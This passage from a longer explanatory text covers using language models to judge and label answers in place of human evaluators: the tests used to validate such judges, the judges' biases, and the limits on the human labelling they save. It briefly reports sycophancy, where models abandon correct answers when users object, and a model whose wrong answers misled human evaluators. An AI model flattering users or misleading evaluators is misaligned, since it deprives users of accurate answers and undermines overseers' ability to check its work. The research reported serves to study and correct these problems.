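The clearest improvement in these studies came when Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct instead of relying on the evaluator's opinion. Developers can train this way only on questions with known answers, but they can also use those questions to test a system trained on preferences. The results from Yao and colleagues suggest that a test for sycophancy should include a user who objects after the model has answered. A model that ignores a wrong suggestion in the first message may still abandon the right answer when the user repeats the suggestion in the second.

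## When a model can replace the human evaluator

A language model can compare two answers in seconds, whereas GDPval's experts needed over an hour for each comparison. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Whether a model judge is good enough depends on whether developers want it to label preference pairs for training, grade a finished system, or assess work that people can't judge well themselves.

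*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared several models' marks for student projects with those of human teaching assistants. Claude Opus 5.5's marks were on average 41 points out of 100 lower than the assistants', but had the highest correlation with them (0.74). Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were on average only 6 points lower, with a correlation of 0.46. Opus 5.5 would be better at judging which of two projects is stronger, because it marks both too low. Its marks would need to be corrected before they were used to decide whether a project should pass.

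A slight bias also does more harm in training than in grading, since training can turn a mild preference into a habit. And a judge's biases are hard to identify when people can't evaluate the work themselves.

### Labelling pairs for training

Anthropic made model feedback well known in December 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, and the developers trained it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still labelled answers for helpfulness. Researchers call training on a model's choices reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

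*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two main ways to use a model judge. The model can pick the better of two answers or give a single answer a score. Comparing every pair of systems takes many more judgements as systems are added, since 10 systems form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Scoring needs only one judgement per answer, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift if developers change the judge model.

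Model judges now do much of this evaluation. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers use the judges' verdicts to compare models, provide rewards for reinforcement learning and filter machine-generated training data. Companies rarely publish how much of their preference data comes from models, but some open projects do.

In the Chinese CHEEMS project, Wen and colleagues had people make about 38,000 comparisons and GPT-4o about 332,000. Some of GPT-4o's choices formed cycles, so the researchers trained a reward model on the human choices and used it to filter GPT-4o's choices until the remaining ones formed a consistent ranking. They also removed some pairs so that longer answers won about as often as shorter ones.

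A reward model trained on the combined data matched people's choices in 86 per cent of comparisons on public prompts and 83 per cent on real users' requests. The best existing reward model matched about 75 per cent on both. GPT-4o itself, acting as a judge, matched only 64 and 73 per cent, so a fairly unreliable judge can still supply useful labels if human choices correct it. However, the same team collected the test choices and the human training choices in much the same way, which probably helped its reward model.

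### Choosing which pairs people should label

CHEEMS used human choices to clean up a model's labels. A developer can also decide, pair by pair, whether to ask a person or a model. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with about 10,000 pairs that had both human and model labels. They built many datasets with different mixtures of the two, and learned to predict how well a reward model would do after training on a given mixture. They could then search for the mixture with the best predicted result and send people only the pairs that mixture assigned to them.

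The best mixtures of human and model labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. The method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Miranda and colleagues found that human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. This may be because a model handles the simplest prompts well enough, while both models and people struggle with the hardest ones.

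This result suggests that model labels can sometimes be better than human ones, not just cheaper. People get tired and disagree with each other, while a model judge applies the same tendencies to every pair. But a developer first needs a set of pairs labelled by both to learn where each is more useful, and the findings may not hold when the judge or the kinds of prompt change.

### Comparing a model with each annotator

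Before using a model to label answers, a developer needs to know whether it is a reasonable substitute for a person. Researchers often measure how frequently a model matches the majority of annotators, but they haven't agreed on how high that rate must be, and individual annotators don't always match the majority either.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with each human annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose Anna, Ben, Carol and a model all compare the same 100 pairs of answers, always choosing one answer as better.

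The test starts by leaving Anna out. For each pair of answers, it checks whether Anna or the model agrees more with Ben and Carol. If Ben, Carol and the model choose the first answer and Anna chooses the second, the model is closer to the others. If Ben and Carol disagree, Anna and the model each agree with one of them, so the result is a tie. The test then repeats this with Ben left out, and again with Carol left out.

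The table gives invented results for all 100 pairs. The person's lead is the share of pairs on which the person was closer minus the share on which the model was closer.

| Person left out | Person closer | Model closer | Tie | Person's lead | p-value (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 | 12 | 72 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 16 | 9 | 75 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Carol | 16 | 4 | 80 | 0.12 | 0.034 |

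The person is closer on the same 16 pairs each time. With two options and three annotators, the person can be closer only when all three people agree and the model disagrees.

The model is a little worse than each person but much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues allow for this with a number, ε (epsilon), which is the lead a person may have before the model counts as too much worse. They use 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If Anna, Ben and Carol are experts, a t-test is used to check whether each person's true lead is below 0.2. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the model if the true lead were exactly 0.2.

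Running three tests gives the model three chances to win by luck, so the usual cut-off of 0.05 is too generous. The correction that Calderon and colleagues recommend compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The model therefore wins against Anna and Ben but not against Carol. It passes, because it needed to win against at least half of the three annotators.

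The result depends heavily on ε. If Anna, Ben and Carol were crowdworkers, ε would be 0.1 and the same model would win against none of them. A model that passes with a large ε judges well enough to justify the saving, but not necessarily as well as a person.

### What passed the test

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots, the task closest to labelling preference pairs. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68 per cent of the time, but each pair had only about two expert labels and the experts often disagreed, which makes it harder for any model to pass.

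A model could also pass one part of a task and fail another. When labelling photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but struggled with shape. Putting four labelled examples in the prompt helped some models pass a summary-rating task that all of them had failed without examples. Asking them to reason step by step often made results worse. Most of these models are now old, but developers still need to test the exact judge, prompt and task they plan to use.

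Calderon and colleagues prove that, when annotators choose between categories, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice would get a perfect score. The test therefore suits a developer who wants one label to represent the group, but not one who wants to learn that 40 per cent of users like short answers, because a perfect judge would never choose the minority's answer. The researchers also warn that a team could make its model look good by comparing it with careless annotators, so readers need to know who the annotators were and how much they agreed.

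### When different people label different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but large preference datasets often come from hundreds of people who each judge a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. It needs at least three human labels for each item, but no record of who gave them.

The AltRA-Test draws a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and takes three human labels for each. It then makes a second set by replacing one of the three labels with the model's. Krippendorff's alpha (α) measures agreement in both sets. If the model has picked up what the annotators' judgements have in common, replacing a person with the model should hardly reduce agreement. The test calculates:

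Adjusted gap = α(mixed) − α(human) + 0.1 × (1 − α(human))

The last term is the allowance for cost, and it grows as people disagree more. The allowance is 0.01 when human agreement is 0.9 and about 0.07 when agreement is 0.28. The test repeats the sampling 300 times, and the model passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted gap is above zero.

Agreement between human evaluators was 0.28 on MultiPref, the set of preference pairs that Miranda and colleagues used. Replacing one human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised average agreement to 0.33. Replacing it with one from Llama-3.1-8B reduced agreement to 0.12, a much larger drop than the allowance permits.

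About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88 per cent of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5 per cent of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98 per cent of the more accurate models. Most of the real models that passed with 300 items needed roughly 70 to 150 items to pass.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 cases. With the best prompting method for each model and dataset, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. But the task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging persuasiveness.

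Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including those for images, video and speech.

A model can also pass the test even though one group of annotators disagrees with it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest testing groups separately if a judge has to represent them.

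### Order and length

Even a judge that passes can have consistent biases, which a developer needs to know about before training a system on its choices. The simplest is a preference for the first or second answer shown. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found that this bias varied widely across 27 sets of comparisons by models from 2023 and 2024. One model chose the first text 92 per cent of the time, and another 11 per cent. In the median set, the order of the texts decided 40 per cent of the comparisons.

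Showing the judge each pair in both orders stops order bias from favouring either answer, but it doesn't recover the judgements that order decided. Suppose a judge prefers answer A in 90 per cent of the cases where it responds to content, but order decides 60 per cent of all cases. A will win half of the cases decided by order, so its overall win rate will be 66 per cent (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5), which makes its advantage look much smaller than it is. Developers can set aside the pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order, or send them to people.

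Length is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. In the CHEEMS data, the answers GPT-4o chose averaged 458 characters and those it rejected averaged 394, a difference of 16 per cent. For people, the averages were 440 and 433, a difference of less than 2 per cent. People and GPT-4o labelled different numbers of prompts, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also found that model judges' preferences differed widely from people's when only the length of the answers varied.

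### A preference for machine-written text

A judge's preference for machine-written text matters most when a person wrote one of the two answers. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. In each pair, a person had written one description and a model had written the other, and the judges were not told which was which.

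The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them only 36 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the rates were 55 to 76 per cent for the models and 29 per cent for people. A developer who used one of these models to test whether GPT-4 wrote better product descriptions than people would conclude that it did, by a wide margin, even though human readers preferred the human-written ones.

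In training, the same bias would bring back the source confound, this time with the machine's answer usually winning. Hiding the source helps with human evaluators, and *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that people had little preference between human and machine texts when the texts were unlabeled. Hiding the source doesn't solve the problem with a model judge, because the model can respond to the style of the text itself.

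Researchers have also suspected that models favour their own writing. Żatuchin re-analysed the 21,828 valid choices in the study by Laurito and colleagues to separate this from a general preference for machine text. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given how attractive each writer's text was to all the judges and how strongly each judge favoured machine text in general. The effect could be zero (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6 points). The general preference for machine text was many times larger.

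Combining the five models into a panel would not have removed the bias, because all five shared it. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the data are public and come from other researchers. The five models are old, and the study covers short descriptions rather than answers to questions.

Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. Another study found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even when they never judged their own answers. Developers can't assume that a judge does or doesn't have this bias, so using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution.

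### Finding a judge's biases automatically

These studies looked for biases that researchers already suspected. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the sparse-autoencoder method from *What's in My Human Feedback?* to model judges. The study collected choices by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on almost 28,000 pairs of answers that people had already judged.

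Some results confirmed earlier findings. For example, fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request helped an answer's chances of being preferred about six percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. Among the new results, all three models favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people slightly favoured the opposite. People were also more favourable than the models to answers that described a difficult situation as a chance for personal growth.

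GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the feature for fulfilling or refusing a harmful request was active. A shared approach to refusals, rather than self-preference, therefore probably explains part of the gap.

How often the judge agreed with people also depended on the setting. On the general data, models and people agreed about 70 per cent of the time. On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with the votes only about 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. It favoured long, formal replies to academic questions, while Reddit users preferred shorter, more casual ones. On legal questions, users liked automatic replies that pointed to outside resources, which GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured.

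None of this shows that the human choices were better. A developer may prefer the models' caution about harmful requests to the choices of LMArena's visitors, and Reddit users may upvote a reply because it is funny or early.

### Grading finished systems

A model needs to agree with humans less closely to grade a system than to label individual pairs, because its random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental grader to compare pieces of difficult professional work as an expert would. It agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement between experts.

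The grader therefore agrees with an expert almost as well as a second expert does, and it is much faster and cheaper. But the disagreements behind the two figures could be of different kinds. If experts differ because each has their own taste, averaging several of them gives a balanced result. But a grader that always scores tidy slides higher will repeat that bias even if it is run a thousand times, and the result will only look more precise.

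Results are much better when the criteria leave little room for taste. *MKA* (2026) compared a model grader with experts on 50 professional tasks, using factual checks such as whether a calculated value was within the permitted range. The weighted κ was 0.91, or about 96 per cent agreement. Human experts agreed almost perfectly. The comparison excluded less substantive criteria, so the figure doesn't cover everything that makes professional work good.

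In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the model grader's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with human scores, close to the agreement among human graders who worked independently. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the scores match, but they consider it enough for a benchmark. *EuroExec* (2026) concludes that people remain the best evaluators of open-ended decisions by company executives, though it tested only one model judge. But later researchers can't easily bring back the same experts to grade a new model.

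### How much human labelling a judge can save

A developer can grade answers with a biased judge and correct its results using some human labels. Suppose a judge approves 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If it approves 72 per cent of a system's answers, about 70 per cent of them are correct, because (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.7. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the evaluation and allows them to differ between kinds of answer. Measuring the rates still requires someone to establish which answers are correct.

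Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a model judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of reliable labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a system answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. A judge that approved every answer without reading it would also be right 90 per cent of the time, so a judge with 90 per cent accuracy may know very little about which answers are wrong. What matters is the correlation, ρ, between its verdicts and the truth. With an unlimited supply of verdicts and the best correction, the number of human labels needed is:

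Labels needed = labels needed without a judge × (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the developer would need 1,000 human labels without a judge. If a judge is 90 per cent accurate and equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, ρ² is 0.39 and the developer needs 610 labels. In the best case, where the judge's only mistakes are rejecting correct answers, the developer needs 556. This best-case figure approaches 500 as the system and the judge both become almost perfect, but never falls below it. A judge that is 97 per cent accurate and equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers would reduce the number to about 270.

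Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than their limit. The limit matters most for the newest systems, since a developer who has just built the best model has no better one to judge it. It matters less when a strong model judges a weaker one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit of saving half the labels applies to measuring a system's accuracy, and not necessarily to training.

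### Judging work that people find hard to judge

Every comparison between a model judge and people uses the people's choices as the standard. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with human annotators. In the earlier experiment on misled evaluators, people accepted most of the wrong answers they saw from one trained model, and a judge that made the same mistakes would have agreed with them perfectly.

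When the right answer is known, a developer can check the judge's answers against it. Omar and colleagues did this with labelled photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the AltRA-Test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy on this task, where people were right 94 per cent of the time. The test would be a much worse guide on tasks where most people make the same mistake.

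Both annotator tests use a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers a system gives. Suppose a judge overrates an odd kind of answer that makes up 1 per cent of a system's output. A random sample of 100 answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that kind. If the judge scores these answers 0.5 higher than the rest, ideal training with β at 0.1 would raise their share to 60 per cent. A judge that passed both tests before training could therefore be badly wrong about most of the trained system's answers.

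Developers can repeat the test on new answers as training continues. With 100 items and three people judging each, every round needs 300 human judgements, far fewer than labelling all the training pairs would take. But the test catches only errors that people can see.

One reply is to give the judge more to rely on than its own impression. *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. For example, a judge of code could run the program, and a judge of a research report could look up its references. This makes part of the work checkable, but someone still has to decide whether the judge ran the right tests or whether an accurate report left out something important.

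Another approach is to keep the human evaluator and use a model to look for mistakes. A person may not notice an error in a long program, but can often confirm it once a model has flagged the line. In 2024, OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Contractors who used CriticGPT caught more bugs than those working alone, and they also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. Evaluators still have to recognise false criticisms, and may stop looking for errors the model hasn't flagged. A developer can test for both problems by planting mistakes in some answers and comparing what evaluators find with and without the model's help.
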